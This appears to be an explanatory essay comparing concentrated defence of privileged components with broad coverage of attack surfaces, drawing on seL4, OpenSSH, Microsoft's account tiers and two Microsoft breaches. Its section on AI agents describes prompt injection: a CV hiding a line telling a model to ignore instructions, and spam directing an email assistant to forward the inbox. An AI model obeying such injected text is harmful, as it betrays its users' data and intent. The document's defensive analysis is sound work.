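# Where to Spend Defensive Effort: Protecting a Few Privileged Components or Every Attack Surface

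## What is being defended, and what an attack costs

Computer security is the practice of controlling who may use or change a computer system and the information in it. Its goal is negative, in that nobody should be able to do what they have no authority to do. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that work on AI agents still draws on, Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that proving this goal has been met requires showing that the defender anticipated every possible threat. No organisation has the people or money to do that, so defenders have to choose where to spend their effort. Some would put most of it into the few parts of a system whose loss would hurt most. Others would spread it over every part that an attacker can touch, because attackers use whatever is left weak. This disagreement is older than modern AI, but software built on language models has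 sharpened it by reading text written by strangers and then acting.

### Basic terms

An asset is whatever the defender wants to keep safe, such as an online shop's customer records. *Glossary* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2022) defines an asset as data, or the systems that manage data, seen as the target of a possible threat.

The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can send input to a system or otherwise act on it. For the shop, it includes the search box, the login form and the port through which administrators connect. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes the points where an attacker can extract data.

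A privileged component is a part of the system that would let an attacker who controlled it do serious harm, because of its authority or its contents. The shop's database administrator account is one, because whoever holds it can read or delete every order. A file of payment keys is also one because of its contents, even though the file doesn't do anything.

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system's security policy to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry includes hardware and firmware as well as software. On a laptop, the core of the operating system belongs to it, since a bug there can let one program read another's memory regardless of the settings. The payment-key file does not, because it enforces nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small because somebody has to read the code line by line to find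 errors in the checks. Ordinary use does not reveal these errors, since ordinary users do not try improper ways to gain access.

Complete mediation means that every access to a protected thing passes through the check that guards it. A file server that checks permissions for people but not for its own backup program lacks this property. Saltzer and Schroeder also applied the principle to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and distrusted systems that store and reuse the result of an old check. In such a system, an employee dismissed at noon may still have a working browser session at five.

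A choke point is a component that many or all attack routes must pass through, such as a single login page for all of a company's applications. If one forgotten application still has its own password form, attackers can use that form to bypass the login page.

The blast radius of a component is the most damage an attacker can do by compromising it. A stolen password for a read-only sales report exposes some figures, while a stolen administrator password can lead to the loss of the whole database. The usual way to shrink the blast radius is least privilege, the rule that each program and user should have only the authority its job needs.

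Attacker cost is the money, time, skill and risk of exposure that an attacker spends for one success. Saltzer and Schroeder called a version of this the work factor and illustrated it with four-letter passwords, of which there are 26⁴, or 456,976. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million a second would need less than half a second. The attacker cost of a defence therefore depends on who is attacking and with what equipment.

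### Agents, prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program around it lets its output trigger actions. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines a language-model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Usage still varies. OpenAI press material collected by Willison describes an agent more loosely, as a system that does work independently on a user's behalf.

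The loop starts when the program gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as one that searches files. The model's output names a tool to run. The program runs it, adds the result to the text so far and feeds the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The user's instructions and whatever the tools return therefore end up in the same text.

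This is exploited by prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to reveal its developer's private instructions. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the model reads while working. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an everyday example. A recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve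 him for interview.

Greshake and colleagues categorized the delivery routes. An attacker can plant text on a web page or in a code repository for a model to retrieve, send it by email, or trick the user into pasting it. The attacker can also split the text, so that a short, harmless-looking piece instructs the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

Injection is dangerous in an agent because of a problem that operating-system designers met decades earlier. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file to receive his debugging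 output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Every line of the compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to mark which one a given write relied on. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for a file he was entitled to write, and he could not have produced one for the billing file.

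### An office assistant

Suppose a company gives each employee an assistant built on a language model. It reads incoming mail, searches the company's files and can send mail in the employee's name. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of design guidelines, describes a similar assistant called Email-Bot and an attack that would also work here. A spam message contains instructions for the assistant to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The assistant has permission for every step, as Tymshare's compiler did, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a bug in the mail program.

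An outsider's words can reach the model through at least eight kinds of input:

- the body of an incoming message
- its subject line and sender name
- attachments, including images with text in them
- older messages quoted further down the thread
- company files that outsiders wrote, such as CVs and invoices
- company files into which a colleague copied text from the web
- text that the employee pastes into a request
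- notes that the assistant keeps between sessions, if an earlier injection got copied into them

The privileged components make a shorter list:

- the credential that opens the mailbox
- the credential that searches company files
- the tool that sends mail
- the code that receives the model's tool requests and runs them

The comparison of eight to four is weak evidence, since a different author would divide both lists differently. But the lists grow for different reasons. The list of inputs grows with every new file format or data source that the assistant can read, and much of this growth happens without anyone in the company deciding on it. The list of privileged components grows only when someone grants the assistant a new power.

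The model sits between the two lists. All eight inputs pass through it, which makes it a choke point for injection, and whoever steers it can do whatever the tools allow. David C describes the blast radius the same way, by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker held the tools directly. Without the tools, a hijacked assistant could still give the employee a false summary of a contract, but it could not send the contract to a stranger. With them, the damage may spread beyond the company. Greshake and colleagues noted that an assistant able to both read and send mail could carry a worm, a message whose injected text makes each recipient's assistant forward it.

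### The two positions

Concentrated defence puts most defensive effort into a small set of privileged components. Its supporters hold that an attacker has to go through those components to do harm, however they got in, and that a team can secure a few components properly but could never secure everything. For the office assistant, they would protect the mail-sending tool and the two credentials, and accept that some injected text will reach the model.

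Broad coverage means spreading defensive effort over every attack surface. Its supporters argue that attackers look for the weakest point and move on when they meet a strong one, and that defenders are often wrong about which components matter. Supporters would screen attachments, mark outside text as untrusted, train the model to resist injected instructions, and monitor all eight inputs, including the mundane ones.

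Almost nobody holds either position without qualification. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended small mechanisms and least privilege, which fit the concentrated view, but warned in the same paper that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms inside the computer may breed "false confidence in the system as a whole". David C gives priority to fixed limits on what an AI system can do, but adds that developers should also make prompt injection harder and log enough to notice attempts. Meta calls its rule a supplement to least privilege and wants several layers of defence around it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, favour enforcement outside the model but accept that defences inside it are worth having as one layer. Nobody who favours broad coverage proposes giving trivial information as much protection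 as the administrator password.

The main dispute is about where to spend additional effort, and people who agree on every principle above can still disagree about it. Suppose the company has one more engineer for a month. She can build a control that holds back suspicious outgoing mail, or she can extend screening to image attachments, which nobody has looked at yet.

### Three questions that run together

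People who argue about where to spend defensive effort often answer only one of three questions but claim to have answered them all. The first is place, or which component to protect. The second is aim, or whether to prevent a compromise or limit the damage after one. The third is strength, or whether to use a hard barrier or friction. A hard barrier makes an action impossible unless the attacker finds a separate flaw, while friction makes an attack slower or more tedious but still possible. Five defences for the office assistant show that the answers vary independently. Meta proposes versions of two of these defences for Email-Bot: the limit on senders and the limit on recipients.

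| Defence | Where it acts | Aim | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier screens incoming text for injected instructions | Input | Prevent | Friction |
| The assistant reads mail from approved senders only | Input | Prevent | Hard barrier |
| Changing the assistant's permissions requires a physical key | Privileged component | Prevent | Hard barrier |
| The assistant sends mail to approved recipients only | Privileged component | Limit damage | Hard barrier |
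| The assistant sends at most twenty messages an hour | Privileged component | Limit damage | Friction |

Protecting a privileged component doesn't always mean building a hard barrier. The hourly cap protects a privileged component but only adds friction, while the rule about approved senders is a hard barrier on an input. An attacker who takes over an approved sender's account can still get past that rule, but this requires a separate flaw.

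Defences for AI agents can also be divided into model-layer and environment-layer defences. Model-layer defences change what a model tends to do, through training, standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt) or classifiers that screen text. Environment-layer defences sit outside the model and limit what it can do, through permissions, network controls or a sandbox (a sealed-off space for running programs). Most hard barriers for agents are in the environment layer, because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data.

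Barriers and friction also differ in how easily the attacker's effort can be estimated. Password guessing is friction, and the effort can be calculated from the number of guesses needed. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that other mechanisms cannot be defeated by systematic search, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in the implementation. They thought it very difficult to estimate how long that would take.

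Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report what one such hunt cost. They ran a language model from their employer, Anthropic, a thousand times over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For under $20,000 in total, it found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so the total is the fairer price of the search. This was one search by the model's own developer, and the price covers discovering a flaw, not building a finished attack. The searchers also had to ration effort, so before starting they had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Files that parsed raw data from the internet or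 handled user logins could be rated 5, so exposure and privilege both counted.

The usual measure for agents is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends heavily on which denominator is used. If one malicious email in twenty works, the rate per attempt is 5 percent, but an attacker who sends a hundred, each with the same independent chance, has a more than 99 percent chance of getting through at least once. The rate also depends on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attack is designed or revised with knowledge of the defence it faces. Narisetty and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker who controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows which defence is in place and can keep trying new wordings against it, but cannot alter the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour)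 or the code that enforces the rules.

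## The case for concentrating on a few privileged components

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different clearances or none. A separate machine for each kind of work was safer but expensive. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for a panel of specialists that no computer on the market could safely run both kinds of work together.

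The panel worried most about a user with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the operating system. Friendly attackers known as tiger teams had been trying this on commercial systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson doubted that repairing the flaws they found would do much to show that a system was secure, since others might remain. Even if a team failed to break in, the system's security would still be unknown.

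### One check that every program must pass

Anderson proposed a mechanism called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted actions in the cells.

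The monitor has to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can modify the monitor can disable it. It must always be invoked, a property Saltzer and Schroeder later called complete mediation. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they can't be sure it meets the other two requirements.

GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read a file, the program had to call the supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The supervisor itself did not qualify as a reference monitor. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

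Anderson inferred from the second requirement that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it too must be tamper-proof and small. Reviewers can therefore test a claim of concentrated defence by counting everything that can bypass or alter the check. The count is often higher than the design indicates.

Saltzer and Schroeder added reasons for keeping privilege scarce. Least privilege limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a system usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a system that lists forbidden actions lets someone in and may go unnoticed.

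### The argument in steps

Put together, the position runs as follows.

1. Code contains flaws, and more code contains more of them.
2. Nobody can remove every flaw from a large system, and testing cannot show that they are gone.
3. People can check a small component completely, or nearly so.
4. Designers should therefore put the authority to do serious harm into a small component, and arrange the rest so that its failures do little damage.

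*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) collects estimates of 0.5 to 6 bugs per thousand lines of code and puts the Linux kernel at 26 million lines. Even the lowest estimate gives the kernel about 13,000 bugs. An operating system's kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, where any code can bypass the system's security. Most of those bugs are probably useless to an attacker, but a single useful one may be enough to get past that security.

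The first three steps support the conclusion only if the large, flawed remainder of the system cannot do serious harm without going through the small component. Otherwise, even a perfect component is of little use. Whether designers can separate the authority from the bulk of the code is an empirical question, and the answer differs from system to system.

### Proving a small kernel correct

The best evidence that people can completely check a small component comes from seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel contains only basic mechanisms, such as memory management and message passing between programs. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, called servers, which the microkernel keeps apart. These servers include the file system, network code and device drivers, which Linux, Windows and macOS run inside the kernel.

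Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, apart from some start-up code, do what its specification says. The proof connects three versions of the kernel: an abstract description of what each request should do, a more detailed version that a computer could execute, and the C code. It shows that every step the C code can take matches a step allowed by the detailed version, which in turn matches one allowed by the abstract description. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every inference. Including its libraries, the proof is about 200,000 lines long.

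The proof places no limits on what user programs may try, so it covers hostile ones. If its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no malformed request can subvert it.

Klein and colleagues spent most of their effort on invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every kernel operation. They proved more than 150 of these, including that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Proving an invariant takes a lot of work because someone has to check the code that handles a particular list or table and also show that no other code in the kernel can corrupt it by accident.

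This helps explain why proof effort grows faster than program length. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, 9 for tools and libraries and 11 for seL4 itself, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need about 6 person-years of proof. Gernot Heiser, who worked on the kernel, has argued on his blog that the method cannot scale to Linux. According to microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), verification effort grows with the square of the code size. Linux is about 3,000 times as long as seL4, so by that rule it would need 9 million times the effort, or roughly 100 million person-years. This extrapolates the rule far beyond anything that anyone has verified. But even if effort grew only in proportion to size, verifying Linux would take 33,000 person-years, and its code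 changes constantly.

The project also showed that even a small codebase can contain many defects before it is checked. Student projects and a port to other hardware had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification then found 144 more, or over 16 per thousand lines. That rate is well above the estimates Biggs and colleagues collected, although seL4 was new and had seen little use. Many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

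The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of hand-written assembly code were correct, and it left out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs and to the enforcement of access rights. For processors with this binary proof, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* no longer lists the compiler as trusted, but it still warns of possible faults in the start-up code, the assembly code and cache handling.

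The kernel's later history is better evidence than the proof alone. In more than 15 years of testing and use, the seL4 project reports finding no functional defects in verified code, but small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. Similar developers in the same project worked on both kinds of code, so the difference probably comes from the proof rather than unusual talent or care. However, the project counts its own defects and has an interest in the result.

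A proof of this kind shows that the code matches the specification, but the specification may still be wrong or incomplete. Klein and colleagues conceded this but replied that their specification is a third as long as the code and easier to reason about. A verified kernel also doesn't make the system around it safe. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that some configurations of seL4 are unverified, and that isolation also depends on how developers design and start the rest of the system. If they give two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will allow those writes.

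Some leaks bypass the access checks. One program can sometimes learn which part of memory another has used by timing its own reads, since recently used data comes back faster. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, was still working towards a proof that seL4 blocks such timing leaks.

Moving code out of the kernel also does not always remove it from the trusted computing base. In seL4, ordinary programs decide how to allocate memory, and Klein and colleagues noted that the module making those decisions still has to be trusted. The module therefore needs to be verified, though its developers can do this separately from the kernel, which is easier.

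### What separation does to real flaws

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure how much harm a microkernel design would prevent. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a standard scoring system rated critical as of late 2017, and asked what each would have done in a hypothetical operating system built on seL4 with all of Linux's functions. Their test case was a hypothetical bug-free application that needed the network, stored files and the display. Two of the three authors classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They had enough information to classify 112 of the flaws.

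| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by separation alone | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the microkernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

Separating a driver from the kernel can limit the damage from a flaw in it. One driver for wireless accessories miscalculated a length and could copy far too much data from the network into memory. In Linux the driver is part of the kernel, so an attacker within radio range might be able to take over the whole machine. In the imagined system the driver would be a separate program with permission to talk to the Wi-Fi server and little else, so the application would not be affected.

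Biggs and colleagues emphasise that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure includes 43 flaws that would still let an attacker read or change data, which may be all the attacker wanted. The 40 percent that disappear completely are a better measure of what the design achieves, but even this is probably optimistic. The study compares the known flaws of a real system with an imagined system that has no flaws of its own, although its servers would contain bugs too. It also assumes that the application encrypts whatever it stores or sends, so it doesn't have to trust the file system or the network code. Biggs and colleagues call this a best case and accept that most existing applications aren't built this way. One of the three classifiers, Heiser, was also among seL4's designers. The study's estimate of statistical uncertainty, about nine percentage points, doesn't cover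 any of these problems.

Separation alone eliminated 33 flaws, and verification eliminated another 12. On these numbers, taking authority away from code did more than proving the remaining code correct. This is encouraging because nearly all defenders lack the resources to produce such a proof.

The five unaffected flaws are a warning, however, that privileged components can be easy to overlook. One was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which few people would have listed as a privileged component. The driver needed access to an internal connection that it shared with other components. Through that connection, an attacker could overwrite the software that starts the phone and so take control before the kernel was running.

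Rebuilding an operating system around a microkernel is a large undertaking, and early attempts went badly. Biggs and colleagues mention IBM's Workplace OS, a $2 billion failure. They attribute much of the trouble to slow message passing, which later designs fixed. Separating parts of a single program takes much less work, and the evidence for it comes from working software.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers over the internet. Before that, the process serving each connection kept the powers of the superuser, the account that can do anything on the machine. A bug in how that process handled network data could give those powers to a stranger who had not logged in.

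This design splits the login server into two processes. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. Before login, it runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty directory. The other process, the monitor, keeps superuser privileges and performs a short list of operations on request, such as checking a password. It accepts only requests that are valid at the current stage of the login and shuts down if it receives any other. The monitor also holds the server's private key, so the unprivileged process can request a signature but can't access the key.

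After the split, 25 percent of OpenSSH's own code still ran with special privilege, or 32 percent counting the outside libraries it uses. Provos and colleagues changed about 2 percent of the existing 44,000 lines and added about 3,000 new ones. The average login with compression took 0.777 seconds, up from 0.775, a difference smaller than the measurement error.

The designers then went through five known flaws that had allowed attackers to become superuser. The split would have contained all five, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Some of the flaws were unknown when the designers wrote the new code, so they could not have designed the split around those flaws. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the designers were judging their own work. Their broader estimate, that two thirds of future flaws would give the attacker no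 extra privilege, assumes that flaws are spread evenly through the code. Code that handles messages from strangers may well have more than its share of exploitable flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

Provos and colleagues acknowledged that a hijacked process can still open network connections and use up the machine's resources. They also assumed that the underlying operating system is secure, which on a Linux server means trusting those 26 million lines. Isolation software has flaws too, some of which AI models have recently found. But the split adds little overhead and has lasted. OpenSSH's documentation describes it as mandatory, and some designers of AI agents have borrowed the idea.

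### Accounts instead of code

Microsoft's tiered administration model applies the same reasoning to an organisation's accounts. Many companies manage their Windows networks with Active Directory, a central database of accounts that determines who may log on to which machine. Anyone who controls the directory controls every account in it. The model puts the directory's servers and the accounts that administer them in Tier 0, other servers and business applications in Tier 1, and employees' computers in Tier 2.

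Administrators have a separate account for each tier they manage, and must never use a higher-tier account to log on to a lower-tier machine, because Windows may keep login credentials in memory, where someone who controls the machine can copy them. Suppose an attacker takes over a receptionist's laptop through a malicious email, then breaks something so that she calls the help desk. If the technician logs on with an account that administers the directory, the attacker can copy its credentials and take over the whole company. If the technician uses a Tier 2 account, the attacker may gain control of many laptops, but not of the directory.

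Microsoft has since made the tiers part of a broader scheme that also covers cloud services. The principle is still to identify the accounts and machines that control everything else and protect them much more strictly.

Tiering only partly meets Anderson's requirements. Restricting Tier 0 administrators to dedicated computers makes the directory harder to tamper with, but nobody can verify the directory completely because its servers run Windows, whose kernel is even larger than Linux's. Tiering gives defenders fewer people and machines to watch closely, which helps a small security team a great deal, but it provides no assurance about the software on those machines.

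Anderson's rule about exemptions applies here too. A backup system that can restore a directory server can also replace it with an altered copy, and a management tool that installs software on the server can install anything. Both belong in Tier 0, even if the company hasn't put them there. If a company protects the directory carefully but forgets the backup system, it leaves attackers an easier route to the directory.

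### The stolen signing key

Losing a component that can open many accounts is a disaster, and this happened to Microsoft in 2023. That May and June, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that US authorities link to China, read mail at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The victims included the US State Department and the Secretary of Commerce.

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the login system issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service accepts any properly signed token. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to make its own tokens, so it didn't need anyone's password. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens made it work for business and government mailboxes as well.

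In 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government body that investigated major incidents, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* that the intrusion was preventable. The key that Storm-0558 used should have been taken out of service long before. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage, and had no automatic system to take over. The Board found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft could not establish how the group obtained the key.

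Supporters of concentrated defence can reply that Microsoft protected this privileged component poorly, and that the lesson is to protect such components better. They are largely right. In Anderson's terms, the key was not safe from tampering, and the check that every token passed through did not work correctly. Extra spending on individual mailboxes, such as on longer passwords or training against fraudulent emails, would have done little to keep out attackers who could sign valid tokens. A month of engineering time spent on replacing old keys automatically would have helped far more.

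The reply works less well as a general defence of the position. If every theft of a privileged component proves that its owner should have protected it better, no incident could count against concentrating on such components. Supporters need a standard they can apply before an attack. For seL4 they have one, because they can check whether the proof is complete. For signing keys, the Board could compare Microsoft with its competitors. That test is useful but weaker, because all of them might be missing the same thing.

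The way the intrusion was discovered also favours spreading defensive effort more widely. The State Department found it because it was paying for detailed mail logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft's monitoring around the key, the component that mattered most, had raised no alarm. The warning came from routine monitoring of ordinary mailboxes, which is the kind of work that a strict policy of concentration would cut first.

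Concentrating effort is also different from concentrating authority. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise any mechanism that all users depend on, because it has to be good enough for all of them. They also recommended requiring two separately held keys where feasible. Microsoft's key was a shared mechanism of the kind they warned about, and it needed no second key. Putting authority into a small component makes the component easier to check, but it also increases the damage if the check misses something.

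Defenders can reduce this risk without giving up on concentration. They can keep the key inside a hardware device that signs tokens but never releases the key, much as OpenSSH's monitor does in software. Attackers who broke in could then forge tokens only while they had access to the device. Defenders can also replace keys often, so that a stolen one soon stops working, or give each group of customers its own key, so that a theft exposes only one group. Separate keys add work, because the security team must store, replace and check each one. Storing them all in one vault means that losing the vault still exposes every group, while spreading them across many places gives the team many more components to protect.

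## The case for covering every surface

Supporters of broad coverage doubt that many organisations can confine the power to do serious harm to a few components. They make four arguments, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

### How ordinary components cause serious harm

The most familiar argument is that attackers choose where to start. They need only one way in, and can then move from the first machine or account to others it can reach, which security staff call lateral movement. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) describes the wide range of methods used by a single Russian espionage group, Midnight Blizzard. The group has used stolen credentials, attacked software suppliers, moved from companies' own servers into their cloud accounts, and exploited service providers to reach the providers' customers.

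Suppose a company has 100 machines and accounts, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of letting an attacker in this year. The chance of at least one break-in is 87 percent. Making the ten most valuable ones perfectly secure lowers it only to 84 percent, while halving the risk on all hundred lowers it to 63 percent. Economists' weakest-link models start from a similar idea. But this calculation only counts break-ins, and a supporter of concentration can answer that a break-in does little harm if the ten most valuable machines and accounts stay secure. The case for covering every surface therefore also depends on attackers having an open route from the other ninety to those ten.

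Such routes are common because a component's value depends on its connections, which change often and which few organisations record well. Suppose a developer connects a test copy of the payroll program to the live salary database to reproduce a bug, then forgets to disconnect it. The company's inventory still lists the program as a test copy, but whoever controls it can now read everyone's salary. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, describes accounts and applications with more permissions than they need as a frequent problem in its guide *Hunting M365 Invaders*. An accurate list of privileged components can become wrong within months. Defenders who put nearly all their effort into protecting what is on that list lose more from the error than defenders who also put some into protecting the payroll copy.

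Flaws that are minor alone can also combine into a serious attack. Modern operating systems load programs at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory often doesn't know where to write. A second flaw that reveals an address can give the attacker the location they need. Jacobs's *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* describes how attackers can chain leaks and memory errors in a phone's modem to run their own code on it remotely. Teams that fix the most severe flaws first will leave the leak until last. Twenty minor flaws form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations are useless to an attacker, but people rarely have time to check them all, and AI models have begun to build such chains.

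An attack that chains several flaws fails if defenders fix any one of them. If they know of a flaw that many such attacks share, they can fix it and ignore the rest, which is a reason to concentrate effort. Chained flaws favour broad coverage only where the attacks have no flaw in common, or where nobody has found the shared flaw.

The last argument is that attackers can do many kinds of harm without compromising a privileged component. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. It needs permission to change the files, which every employee who works on them already has. An administrator's password would let it spread further, but one clerk's access to a shared folder may be enough to stop a department from working.

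Thieves can also take data directly from an ordinary application. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p exploited flaws in a product that companies use to transfer files and stole data from it. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people.

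A supporter of concentration could reasonably argue that a program holding so much data was a privileged component because of its contents. But that makes the list of privileged components much longer. If it includes every server and shared folder with valuable contents, protecting the list becomes hard to distinguish from broad coverage.

### From a test account to executives' mail

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected Midnight Blizzard in its corporate systems. The US and UK governments identify the group as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had broken in without a signing key like the one Storm-0558 used in 2023.

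The group began with a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. It limited the number of accounts and attempts so that the failures would not trigger a block. It also routed its traffic through home internet connections, which made the attempts hard to tell from ordinary users' logins.

One password worked on an old account in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings. The account did not have multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

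Through this account, the group found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program permission to use certain data. The group then created more OAuth applications and a user account to approve them in the corporate environment. It used the test application to give the new ones a role that gives access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024), the mailboxes the group accessed included those of some of Microsoft's senior leaders.

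Microsoft did not say where the group created its applications. *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, assumes that the group avoided the corporate environment because Microsoft almost certainly monitors it closely. If so, the group prepared the attack where it expected the least attention.

A defence that ranked components by value would have put the executives' mailboxes near the top and the test account near the bottom. There was some justification for ranking the account low, since it mattered mainly as a route to something else. But the defence would have missed the test application, which seemed unimportant because of its age and purpose but had permissions that made it one of the most dangerous programs in the company.

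Supporters of concentration can reasonably reply that the application was itself a privileged component that nobody had listed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing your Microsoft environment after the Midnight Blizzard attack* infers that its permissions gave the attackers the rights of a global administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant. Microsoft's account neither states this nor rules it out. If the inference is right, the application belonged in Tier 0 under Microsoft's own model. On this view, the incident doesn't count against the idea of concentrated defence, because Microsoft failed to carry it out.

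The reply is correct about the application, but it also partly supports covering every surface. To put a forgotten test application on the list, someone has to examine the permissions of every account and application, including those that look worthless. Microsoft now recommends this kind of audit, with extra scrutiny for identities that are unknown or no longer in use. Defenders can therefore concentrate their strongest protection on a few components, but they have to search everywhere to find them. General knowledge of the danger was not enough either, since Microsoft had already warned others about this kind of abuse, according to the headline of SC Magazine's *Microsoft fell victim to OAuth attack it issued warning about*.

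Requiring multifactor authentication on every account would have been a simpler way to block this route. Guessing the password would not have been enough, and nobody would have needed to know what the test application could do. Microsoft's current policy would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the tenant today. A patient, state-funded group might still have found another way in. But the measure works even when a company doesn't know which accounts matter, so it is especially useful to companies with poor records, and even Microsoft's records were evidently not good enough.

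### Removing a class of flaw everywhere

Defenders can sometimes remove one kind of flaw from every surface at once, without inspecting each surface separately. The best-documented example is memory safety. Programs written in C or C++ can read or write outside the memory allocated to a piece of data, or keep using memory after releasing it. Attackers exploit these errors to take control of the program. Languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent nearly all of them, either by rejecting the faulty code before it runs or by stopping the program before it makes an invalid memory access.

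Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most old code alone. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, although most of the code was still in unsafe languages.

Flaws are concentrated in new code and become rarer as people find and fix them. Google models this as exponential decay. If the average flaw lasts 2.5 years, the share remaining after *t* years is e^(−*t*/2.5), or about 13.5 percent after five years. New code would then have 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Google gives this ratio using flaw lifetimes from Android and its Chromium browser project. Lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software give a ratio of 3.4.

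Google also simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to safe languages. The number of memory-safety flaws fell even while the amount of unsafe code grew, because the unsafe code was getting older on average. A company can therefore gain much of the benefit without rewriting everything.

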